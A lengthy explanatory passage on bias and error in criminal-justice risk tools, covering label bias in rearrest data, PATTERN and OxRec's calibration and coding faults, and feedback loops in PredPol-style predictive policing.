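Nobody can count the reoffenders whom police miss, so another approach, called sensitivity analysis, is to ask how many there would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied it to risk scores in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They supposed that some people with no new arrest were "hidden recidivists" and counted them as reoffenders.

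The invented table of 200 people in the first section shows how it works. It had 80 people rearrested, 16 of whom the tool had rated low risk, and 120 not rearrested, 36 of whom it had rated high risk. Let *h* be the number of hidden reoffenders, some rated high and the rest low. Then

true false positive rate = (36 − hidden reoffenders rated high) ÷ (120 − *h*)

true false negative rate = (16 + hidden reoffenders rated low) ÷ (80 + *h*).

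If *h* is 10 and the tool rated all ten people high risk, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 24% and the false negative rate from 20% to 18%. If it rated all ten low risk, the rates rise to 33% and 29%. Mislabelling ten people out of 200 can therefore shift the false negative rate by up to nine points, and an analyst can't tell from the arrest data which case is real.

The paper assumes, for simplicity, that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended and that all the hidden reoffenders are white. With the second assumption, it in effect measures how much more often white reoffenders escape arrest than Black ones. In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, white defendants had a lower rearrest rate than Black defendants, and 12% of white defendants would have to be hidden reoffenders to make the true rates equal. Even with the true rates equal, the racial gaps in error rates grew for most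 ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low ratings.

COMPAS had passed a test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested equally often. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if 20 white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested and all of them had a score of 8, where the two groups already differed most. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden in this way, it would take 30. A separate regression-based test suggested that COMPAS would fail whatever scores the hidden reoffenders had, once they made up about 7% of white defendants.

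Label error can make a tool look more biased than it is, as well as less. A score that researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been equally accurate for both races as a predictor of reoffending. In that case, adjusting it to match the arrest data would have made it less fair.

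These thresholds are low, but most of them assume the least favourable arrangement of hidden reoffenders. In the paper's simulations, hidden reoffenders were scattered across the range of scores, which makes the extreme cases unlikely. The assumption that white reoffenders escape arrest more often is plausible for drug crime but doubtful for robbery and assault, given the 16-state figures. The method is best at showing that a finding is fragile, and it can't show that the finding is false.

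### Charges that do not end in conviction

Police decisions can distort a risk tool's inputs as well as the outcome it predicts. In San Francisco, the officer who brings an arrested person to jail chooses the booking charges, with almost no oversight. Someone caught with one illegal gun might be booked for three. The district attorney can drop inflated charges, but that usually takes about two days, and by then the city's risk tool has already produced its recommendation.

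The tool is the Public Safety Assessment, developed by the foundation Arnold Ventures and used in more than 40 jurisdictions. In the version that San Francisco piloted, it gave each person a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The current charge had no effect on the two scores, but it could trigger the flag. Staff looked up the two scores in a grid to get one of four recommendations, from release without active supervision to "Release Not Recommended". A booking charge such as robbery then moved the person straight to the harshest recommendation, and some less serious charges moved the person up one level.

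Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, matched 1,916 of these assessments from 2016 and 2017 to court records. For the completed cases, they reran the tool's rules using only the charges that led to a conviction. The share of people with an automatic "Release Not Recommended" fell from 29.4% to 8.7%, and the share with a violence flag fell from 20.2% to 9.3%. In 27.4% of cases, charges that did not lead to a conviction had made the final recommendation stricter.

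Unproven charges triggered the automatic exclusion for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others. Yet the charges raised the final recommendation about equally often in both groups (27.2% and 27.5%). Black defendants more often started at or near the harshest level, so the extra charges had less room to raise their recommendations. Lum and colleagues warn that if a city made its grid more lenient, the disparity could appear in the final recommendations. They had no data on what judges did with the recommendations.

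Some of the defendants counted in the 27% figure probably did what the police alleged, but prosecutors couldn't prove it or dropped the charge in return for a guilty plea in another case, so the figure is not the rate of overcharging. When the researchers left out people who had pleaded guilty only to charges from other cases, the figures fell but the pattern remained. Conviction data can also be wrong in the other direction. Some convictions may result from overcharging, because a person in jail may plead guilty just to get out, and an inflated booking charge can set the starting point for plea bargaining.

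### Rearrest, reconviction or return to prison

Developers who distrust arrest as a label can use a later stage of the criminal process instead. Reconviction requires a guilty plea or a court's finding of guilt, so using it excludes many arrests of innocent people. Reimprisonment also excludes convictions that bring only a fine or a community sentence, which focuses the label on offences that courts treat as serious.

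Conviction and reimprisonment records also leave out crimes that police never solved. If courts convict 70% of the people arrested in both Northside and Southside, the counts fall from 240 and 160 to 168 and 112, and Northside still looks 1.5 times as risky as Southside. If judges are also quicker to imprison people from one district, using reimprisonment as the label will add a distortion that arrest did not have. Convictions and reimprisonments are also rarer than arrests and take longer to appear in the records. A conviction may take years, whereas a new arrest is recorded almost at once, which is one reason studies of COMPAS could use a two-year window.

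Prison records can also mislabel people as reoffenders, as Singh and Castillo (2026) found in Catalonia in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Prisons there use a risk tool called RisCanvi, which counts people as reoffenders if they return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Courts are slow enough that some people finish one sentence and then go back to prison for a crime they committed before the first one began. A simple count of returns would wrongly mark them as reoffenders. Staff used to apply the legal rules by hand, which took so long that RisCanvi often lacked recent training data.

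Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program. For each released person, it goes through the court cases, skipping any connected with the sentence just served. Among cases that ended in conviction, it finds the earliest crime dated after the release and counts the person as a reoffender if that date falls within five years. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of the results and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the two sides agreed completely. They also checked the program against existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The program then labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 39% of them as reoffending, and Singh and Castillo used these labels to fit new models.

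They object to rearrest as a label because an arrest has not been through a court and because arrest rates often differ between groups. Their method deals better with the first problem than with the second, since people whom police never arrest almost never appear in prison records. It does not fully solve the first problem, because the program, according to its published outline, also counts people whom a court has detained before trial, some of whom may later be acquitted. It also uses the date of detention instead of the date of the alleged crime. Agreement with the experts shows that the program applies the department's definition faithfully, but not that the definition captures reoffending.

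The five-year window picks up reoffending that a two-year window would miss, but nobody released in 2019 could count as a non-reoffender until 2024. A prison service that plans sentences over years can accept that delay, but a bail court needs to predict what a defendant will do in the few months before trial, which a five-year prison label doesn't measure. Rearrest will probably remain the usual label for bail decisions, ideally broken down by offence and checked against local arrest rates.

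## Choices and mistakes made in building the model

Two teams with the same complete records and accurate labels could still build tools that score the same person differently. Each team has to decide which variables to use, whether to use one formula for every group, which errors to minimise and where "high risk" begins. Programmers then write the formula into software, and mistakes at that stage can go unnoticed for years.

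### Leaving race out

Most builders leave race out. Two people with identical records then get identical scores, but race can still affect scores through the variables that remain. Imagine that a court releases 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and that more of the Black defendants have an earlier arrest:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| With an earlier arrest | 60 | 30 |
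| Share of these with a new arrest | 50% (30 people) | 40% (12 people) |
| Without an earlier arrest | 40 | 70 |
| Share of these with a new arrest | 30% (12 people) | 20% (14 people) |

A model that uses both race and earlier arrests can match all four percentages. It starts at 20%, adds 20 points if the defendant has an earlier arrest and adds 10 points if the defendant is Black. Its predictions average 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A race-blind model predicts (30 + 12) ÷ 90 = 46.7% for everyone with an earlier arrest and (12 + 14) ÷ 110 = 23.6% for everyone else. Its predictions average 37.5% for Black defendants and 30.5% for white defendants.

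Removing race from the model shrank the gap from 16 points to 7 and raised the weight on an earlier arrest from 20 points to 23. Two thirds of the people with an earlier arrest are Black, compared with 36% of those without one, so the arrest variable picks up part of the race variable's effect. A neighbourhood variable would do the same in a city where Black and white residents live in different areas.

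Whether the blind scores are unfair depends on why the figures differ. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the scores reflect that difference in policing. If the arrests reflect conduct accurately, the blind model understates the risk of every Black defendant in the table and overstates the risk of every white one.

PATTERN, the tool that scores people in US federal prisons, has no race variable either. It meets a requirement in the First Step Act of 2018 for a system to assess prisoners' risks and needs. The Act was passed mainly to reduce reoffending by directing programmes to federal prisoners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*. PATTERN's main scale for men runs from −22 to 109 points, with up to 40 points for criminal history and up to 35 for being young. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation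 of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. On their last assessment, Black men averaged 42.8 points and white men 29.8. Multiplying the points for each category by the share of each group in it shows that criminal history accounts for about 6.6 points of that 13-point gap, and age for another 4.1 because the Black men were younger on average.

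In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp defended the use of criminal history in risk scoring. They studied 34,794 federal offenders whom probation officers had scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Black and white offenders with the same score had essentially the same chance of a new arrest. Black offenders scored higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history mediates between race and future arrest and is not a proxy for race. In their account, Black offenders tend to have longer records, and people with longer records are more likely to be arrested again, whatever their race.

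An earlier arrest helps rank people of the same race by risk, which a variable that only stood in for race could not do. In the table above, it goes with 20 extra points of risk both among Black defendants and among white defendants. PATTERN as a whole also ranks people within each race, with an AUC of 0.75 among Black men and 0.80 among white men. Other arguments for using criminal history are that it concerns what people have done rather than who they are and that, as Skeem and Lowenkamp noted, federal sentencing guidelines already take it into account.

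Their finding does not rule out label bias, because they used arrest as the outcome, and closer policing both lengthens people's records and adds new arrests. Arnold and colleagues found that in New York, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Criminal history can therefore be both a good predictor and a source of unfairness. The case for using it is probably strongest for convictions for serious offences and weakest for minor drug arrests.

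### One formula for different groups

Builders often fit a single formula to everyone, partly because small groups provide too few cases to fit separate ones. A single formula is inaccurate when the same answers imply different risks in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. A judge who read a woman's score as if it were a man's would have overestimated her risk.

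When a model gives two groups the same estimate despite their different reoffending rates, the usual way of fitting it produces a larger error for the smaller group, because it minimises the total error over everyone in the data. Suppose 800 men and 200 women gave identical answers, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend. A model with no variable for sex gives them all the same estimate, and the one with the smallest total squared error is the overall average, (400 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 46%. That is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimate would be 40%, which is 10 points out for each group.

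One remedy is to add sex as a variable. OxRec, which Oxford researchers developed and Dutch probation services adopted, subtracts 1.364 from a woman's score for violent reoffending, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security. OxRec uses Cox regression, in which the score is an exponent, so a woman's estimated rate of violent reoffending is e^(−1.364) ≈ 0.26 times that of a man with the same answers.

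PATTERN has separate formulas for men and women. Its general scale covers any return to federal custody and any new arrest, except for most traffic offences. On this scale, a current violent offence adds 5 points for a man and 1 for a woman. The resulting risk categories correspond to similar reoffending rates for both sexes. Of those rated low risk, 31% of men and 34% of women reoffended by this definition within three years.

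Doing the same for race would mean giving people with identical records different scores because of their race, which is what builders are trying to avoid when they leave it out. PATTERN therefore pools five racial and ethnic groups, and a given score does not mean the same thing for all of them. The National Institute of Justice review compared each group's three-year outcomes with those of white people of the same sex who had the same score:

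| Difference from white people with the same score, in percentage points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 (not statistically significant) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 |

A minus sign means that the group reoffended less than its scores implied, relative to white people. Native Americans, who made up 4% of the men, reoffended much more. Among men whom the general scale rated minimum or low risk, 53% of Native Americans reoffended, compared with 26% of white men.

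The difference for Black men reverses on the separate violence scale, where they were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. Lowering Black men's scores on both scales would therefore make the violence scale less accurate.

The gap for Black men on the general scale has widened in successive reviews. According to the 2024 review, changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed, although the tool already overpredicted rearrest for Black women in the data used to develop it. In 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest as the label. The change might remove part of the disparity, but as of the 2024 review nobody knew when the data would be ready.

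As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no newer review of PATTERN, although the Act requires one every year. The delay matters because everyone in the latest review had left prison before the bureau started using PATTERN in January 2020. The researchers calculated those people's scores afterwards from old records, so the published figures are weak evidence of how the tool performs when staff and prisoners know that the scores have consequences.

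### Where "high risk" begins

A cut-off implies a view about which mistakes are worse. Let *p* be a person's chance of reoffending, and suppose that missing a future reoffender is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not have reoffended. Flagging the person then does less expected harm when

*p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*).

If missing a reoffender is as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not reoffend, the cut-off should be 50%. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off should be 20%. The formula can also be used in reverse to work out the relative weight an existing cut-off gives to the two mistakes. Besides OxRec, Dutch probation workers use STATIC-99R, a points scale for men suspected or convicted of sex offences.

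| Scale | "High" begins at | Implied value of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec, any reoffending | 50% | 1 |
| OxRec, violent reoffending | 30% | 2.3 |
| STATIC-99R, sexual reoffending | 19.6% | 4.1 |

The cut-off is lower where the feared crime is worse, which makes sense, though the designers may not have reasoned this way. But the same word describes very different risks. Someone with a 25% risk would be "high" on STATIC-99R, "medium" on OxRec's violence scale and "low" on its general scale. Workers who use STATIC-99R see its points and category but no percentage, and the inspectorate warned that they could misread the result.

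The most important cutoff in PATTERN is between low and medium risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and violence scales earn five more days. On the general scale, medium risk begins at 40 points for men and 39 for women.

These cut-offs produce very different error rates for men and women. The general scale's AUC does not show this difference, because it is 0.78 for both. When medium and high count as positive, the false positive rate is 29% for men and 11% for women, and the false negative rate is 30% for men and 64% for women. The scale therefore places nearly two thirds of the women who go on to reoffend below the line, where they can earn the extra credit.

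Moving a cut-off also changes the effect on racial groups. The US attorney general changed the general scale's cut-offs in April 2022, which the National Institute of Justice says reduced the tool's racial impact. A large difference remained in the latest review, which used the new cut-offs. Among men who did not reoffend, the general scale put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men at medium or high risk.

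### Putting PATTERN into practice

PATTERN also shows how clerical mistakes can enter a tool. In January 2021, the first official review reported discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the risk items. The prison bureau corrected the typing errors on its forms but kept the existing weights while officials discussed how to recalculate them. Consultants then rebuilt the tool from corrected data and published version 1.3 in December 2021. The bureau formally adopted it in April 2022, after more than two years of scoring prisoners with weights derived from faulty data.

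The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found that version 1.3 ranked people well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 across its scales and test samples. But correcting the coding errors did not fix the over- and underprediction by race. The consultants found much the same problem when they reexamined the data behind version 1.2, so the coding errors had not caused it.

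A smaller mismatch remained after the rebuild. PATTERN subtracts points for prisoners enrolled in classes for the GED, a high-school equivalency certificate. The developers counted people on the waiting list as not enrolled when they tested the tool, but the bureau counts them as enrolled. On the general scale, this lowers the score of a man on the waiting list by 1 point and a woman's by 3, which matters only to people close to a cut-off.

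### OxRec in the Netherlands

The mistakes in OxRec were larger, and nobody corrected them for about seven years. Dutch probation services started using it in 2018 when advising prosecutors and courts, and by 2023 were applying it more than 43,500 times a year. From 13 characteristics, such as age, drug use and income, it estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. The inspectorate examined the program code in 2025 and found three faults, all present from the start:

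- The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made prisoners' risk look too low and other people's too high.
- The software classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the prisoners' formula after all, so this mistake had no further effect on them.
- The weight for drug misuse in the general formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571. This multiplied a drug user's estimated rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77.

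The inspectorate also objected to how the probation services had adapted the model. Its weights were fitted to data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. When tested on 15,401 Dutch people, the model greatly overestimated their risk and ranked them less well than the Swedes, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75. The developers scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor but did not refit the weights. The Dutch services also defined 11 of the 13 variables differently. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, but voluntary work and caring for children also counted in the Netherlands.

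The Dutch version leaves out two of the original variables. The test data had no information on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the model scores everyone as not having it, which makes the risk estimate too low for people who do. The services dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, giving everyone 30.75% of its weight because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

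The inspectorate called this a poor way to remove a variable, because all the weights depend on one another, and said that the services should have refitted the model. Refitting would probably make the predictions more accurate, but it can also leave a larger gap between groups. In the race-blind example above, giving everyone half the weight for race would produce scores of 45% and 25%, and a gap of 6 points between the groups. Refitting produced a gap of 7 points, because the model put more weight on arrests, which captured some of the effect of race. A refitted OxRec could put more weight on income and neighbourhood in the same way.

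To measure the combined effect of these faults, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, through both the intended formula and the faulty version. For general reoffending, the faulty version's estimate was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. It put 14.4% of combinations in too low a category and 6.7% in one that was too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) described this as wrong assessments in about a quarter of recommendations.

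That description overstates what the simulation showed. The simulation counted every combination once, however rare it is among real people. Three of the four categories for time in prison cover stays of six months or more, so the simulation probably gave too much weight to long-term prisoners, whose estimated risk the swap lowered. Real caseloads also include suspects and people with non-prison sentences, whose estimated risk the swap raised. The intended formula still included migration background, so the simulation also counted the decision to leave it out as an error. The faults were real, but they could have affected well over or well under 21% of people, and underestimates may have made up a smaller share of the errors than in the simulation.

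Seena Fazel, who co-developed OxRec, said in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the errors arose in the local software, without the developers' involvement, and that the inspectorate had overstated their impact. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. An average can hide large individual errors if overestimates cancel underestimates. The inspectorate's figures would also shrink, to about 2 points, if averaged this way. Fazel added that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness. This limits the overall effect of leaving it out, but doesn't help those people or anyone assessing them.

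Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because the developers had revised it for Dutch use. Both sides are partly right. The revision adjusted the overall level of risk to the Netherlands but left the relative importance of age, drugs and income as it was among Swedish prisoners.

The other dispute is about the neighbourhood and income variables. In 2020 the legal scholar Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The responsible minister replied that it selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity, but did not explain why it could not do both. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both variables likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation services had no such proof. They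 had said that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average, which suggests that it does little harm but also that dropping it would have little effect on the predictions.

Coenradie, a member of parliament for the party JA21, took the opposite side in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), written questions that the government answered on 4 March. State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic. Coenradie also asked whether it was responsible to remove proven risk factors for fear of alleged discrimination. Van Bruggen answered that the services would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified distinctions between people, and that they were still investigating this. Refitting OxRec on Dutch data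 with and without the two variables would show how much they add to its accuracy, but the inspectorate found that nobody had made that comparison.

The probation services corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report came out. Their staff now rely on structured professional judgement, with checks such as review by a colleague. The services intend to bring the tool back once they have made all the improvements, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). They are also examining whether the EU's AI Act applies to OxRec.

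The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody can now tell whether they changed any advice or sentence. Probation workers' judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, but that figure doesn't show how often the score changed their minds. The services could still run the answers they have collected since 2018 through the correct formula, which would at least show how many people were put in the wrong category. Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in autumn 2026 on the improvements.

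## How predictions change the data they learn from

Unlike the faults in OxRec's code, errors in a patrol forecast can get worse with use because of the feedback loop between patrols and police records. In the Oakland simulation, the loop widened a gap already present in the drug records. Later work has shown that a loop can also create a gap between two districts with identical crime.

### PredPol's formula and its daily cycle

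PredPol's method appears in full in a paper by Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, two of whom had founded the company. The program divides a city into boxes 150 metres square. For each box *n* it calculates

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every earlier incident *i* on record in that box.

- λₙ(*t*) is the number of incidents per day that the model expects in the box at time *t*.
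- μₙ is the box's background rate, which reflects lasting features of the place.
- *t*ᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, so *t* − *t*ᵢ is the number of days since it happened.
- θ is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly sets off. It has to be below 1, or the aftershocks would never die out.
- ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. The average delay before an aftershock is 1 ÷ ω days.
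- *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718….

In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. One day after a burglary, the extra risk is 0.3 × 0.1 × *e*^(−0.1) = 0.027, which more than doubles the box's rate to 0.047. After 30 days, the extra risk has fallen to 0.0015.

The program estimates μ, θ and ω from past records. If a second burglary follows a day after the first, the current estimates give it a 0.02 ÷ 0.047 = 42% chance of belonging to the background and a 58% chance of being an aftershock. The program calculates these probabilities for every incident, uses them to re-estimate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A new record can therefore raise a box's forecast sharply for a few weeks through the aftershock term. It can also raise the background rate, which increases the forecast slightly for as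 long as the record stays in the data.

In the Los Angeles trials the paper describes, software copied new crime reports to PredPol's servers every hour. At 4 a.m. the program refitted the formula to the previous 365 days of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, then ranked the boxes. Commanders printed a map of the top 20 for each shift and handed it out at roll call. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls and did whatever policing they thought suitable. Any new burglary or theft that entered the police records, from whatever source, counted in the next morning's forecast.

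In the Southwest division, 97% of the boxes PredPol marked for patrol were still on the map the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the boxes a human crime analyst chose. Officers who followed PredPol would have kept going back to the same blocks, which gives a feedback loop time to build up.

The formula does not include patrols, so it cannot distinguish a box with twice as much crime from one where officers looked twice as hard. Mohler and his co-authors acknowledged that police intervention was "unaccounted for by the model" and suggested adding patrol times and locations to later versions.

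### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this cycle to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, visits A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts the ball back.
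2. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of district A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ideally, a district with 30% of the crime would get 30% of the patrols. The set-up favors the software by assuming that the officer is unprejudiced and finds crime at each district's true rate. To begin with, only discovered incidents count.

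Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but the urn starts 75% red. About 75% of patrols go to A, and because crime is equally common in both districts, about 75% of the new balls are red. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, and the red share has no tendency to move towards 50%.

In the long run, the share of patrols sent to A settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With three red and one black, the average final share for A is 75%, and A ends up with most of the patrols 87.5% of the time. With 60 red and 20 black, the average is still 75%, but the result nearly always falls between 65% and 85%. A longer record, represented by more starting balls, means the result varies less, but it also makes a wrong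 starting ratio harder to correct. If an officer instead chose the district by tossing a coin each morning, half of the discovered incidents would come from each district, which matches the true split.

Now let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. If *b* is the share of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11*b* ÷ (0.10(1 − *b*) + 0.11*b*).

When *b* is 50%, the formula gives 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But when *b* reaches 52.4%, it gives 54.8%. The share of black balls is always slightly higher among the new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols, whatever the urn held at the start.

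That can take a very long time. Black balls multiply only 10% faster than red ones, so an urn that starts evenly split would, on its average path, have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before 90% of its balls were black. For a real police force with such similar districts, the starting records would matter far more than the one-point difference in crime. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model drops old records, as PredPol does after a year.

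The researchers also ran the urn model with figures from the Oakland study, giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The area with the most drug records had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the area with the second most had 2.82. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Adding reports from the public

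Reported incidents enter the records whether or not a patrol is nearby, so they can limit the feedback loop. To see by how much, suppose that A has a crime rate of 0.1 and B a rate of 0.2, that the public reports crime at these rates, and that reported and discovered incidents each get half the weight. Let *x* be A's share of patrols.

On an average day, A gains 0.05 balls from reports and 0.05*x* from patrols. B gains 0.10 from reports and 0.10(1 − *x*) from patrols. The total is 0.25 − 0.05*x*. The urn stops drifting when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

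*x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*) ÷ (0.25 − 0.05*x*).

This simplifies to *x*² − 4*x* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, so District A gets about 26.8% of the patrols. It has a third of the crime and should get 33.3%. It gets 6.5 points less than it should, but it doesn't lose all its patrols. If discovered incidents had 90% of the weight, A would get only 8.9%, and if the model ignored them, it would get the correct 33.3%.

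Reports also remove the influence of the starting records. If crime rates are equal and reports have any weight, the share settles at 50% whatever the urn's starting mix. But this requires people in both districts to report the same proportion of crimes, and the Bogotá survey found large differences in reporting.

The strength of the loop therefore depends on how many records come from patrols. Patrols could produce most records of drug offences but probably produce few of burglary and car theft, which supports PredPol's defence that its software avoided the problem by leaving out drug crime and arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests, too few to have added much to the arrest data. The patrols may have discovered more incidents than that, because officers can record a crime without arresting anyone.

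### Discarding some of what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how likely a patrol was to be sent to the area. In their urn model, finding a crime leads to a second draw, and a new ball is added only if the two balls drawn differ in colour.

If both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100, officers discover about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The rule discards 90% of the incidents in A and 10% of those in B. This leaves about 9 in each, so the forecast is now correctly the same for both districts.

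The rule also works when crime rates differ. The chance of adding a red ball is the chance of a patrol in A (*x*) times A's crime rate times the chance that the second ball is black (1 − *x*). For a black ball, it is (1 − *x*) times B's crime rate times *x*. Both products contain *x*(1 − *x*), so red and black balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. Reported incidents don't need this filter because they don't depend on patrols. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, filtering only the discovered incidents brings A's share back to 33.3%.

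This method discards 82 of the 100 incidents in the 1,000-day example. A related method keeps them all and divides each count by the chance of a patrol, so that 90 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both give 100. Survey statisticians use the same idea when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

The correction filters the input, so it can work without any change to the forecasting software. The team tested it on an implementation of PredPol's formula with the Oakland data, simulating a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level, and adding many reported incidents did not fully fix this. With the filter, the share stayed around the right level, though it was still noisy.

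In these tests the officer chose between two areas at random, with odds that followed the forecast, so the researchers knew the chance of a patrol in each. But if a box on a top-20 map is certain to get a patrol, the rule discards everything officers find there, and no rule can recover incidents from boxes that officers never visit. To use the correction, a police force would have to send some patrols at random to low-ranked places and log whether each incident came from the public or from an officer.

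### What the urn leaves out

Patrols in the urn model record crime but never prevent it. If real patrols deter offenders, recorded crime will fall in the areas they cover, and the feedback can lower the forecasts for those areas instead of raising them. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a forecast might then move officers away from places where they are deterring crime.

The Los Angeles trials offer weak evidence that patrols deterred crime. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside PredPol's boxes on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. If the patrols had mainly caused more crimes to be recorded, the second figure should have been higher. But the comparison is between only 46 crimes and 38, so the difference could easily be chance.

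The urn model also has only two districts. Ensign and colleagues expect the same runaway effect with more districts and think their correction would still work, although the very small patrol probabilities could cause technical problems. The model does not cover forecasts that use other information, such as demographics, or several types of crime that police discover at different rates.

The assumption they consider most important is that both reported and discovered incidents follow the true crime rate. If that is false, the feedback loop remains, but the correction, which filters incidents by patrol probability, may fail. For example, if officers in one district record twice the share of the crimes they see as officers elsewhere do, the filter leaves that two-to-one distortion in place.

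### Baltimore over 300 days

Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to test whether PredPol is worse than the hot-spot maps it was meant to improve on, which an urn model cannot show. Their simulation assigned officers to neighbourhoods every day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. The first forecast used all earlier records. After that, a real crime entered the data only if a simulated officer detected it or the public reported it. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so *k* officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5^*k*, or 87.5% for three officers.

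The researchers simulated eight scenarios, 20 times each, by combining 40 or 400 officers, a reporting rate of zero or 40%, and either all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults. Besides PredPol, they tested two density maps of past crime, one based on the last month and one on the same longer history that PredPol used.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, averaged over the 300 days, in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five scenarios when the measure was each neighbourhood's share of officers, and in six when the measure was officers relative to crime. But its policing became less even over time more often than that of the other methods:

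| Number of scenarios, out of eight | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most even across neighbourhoods, on average | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Became less even across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in share of officers grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |

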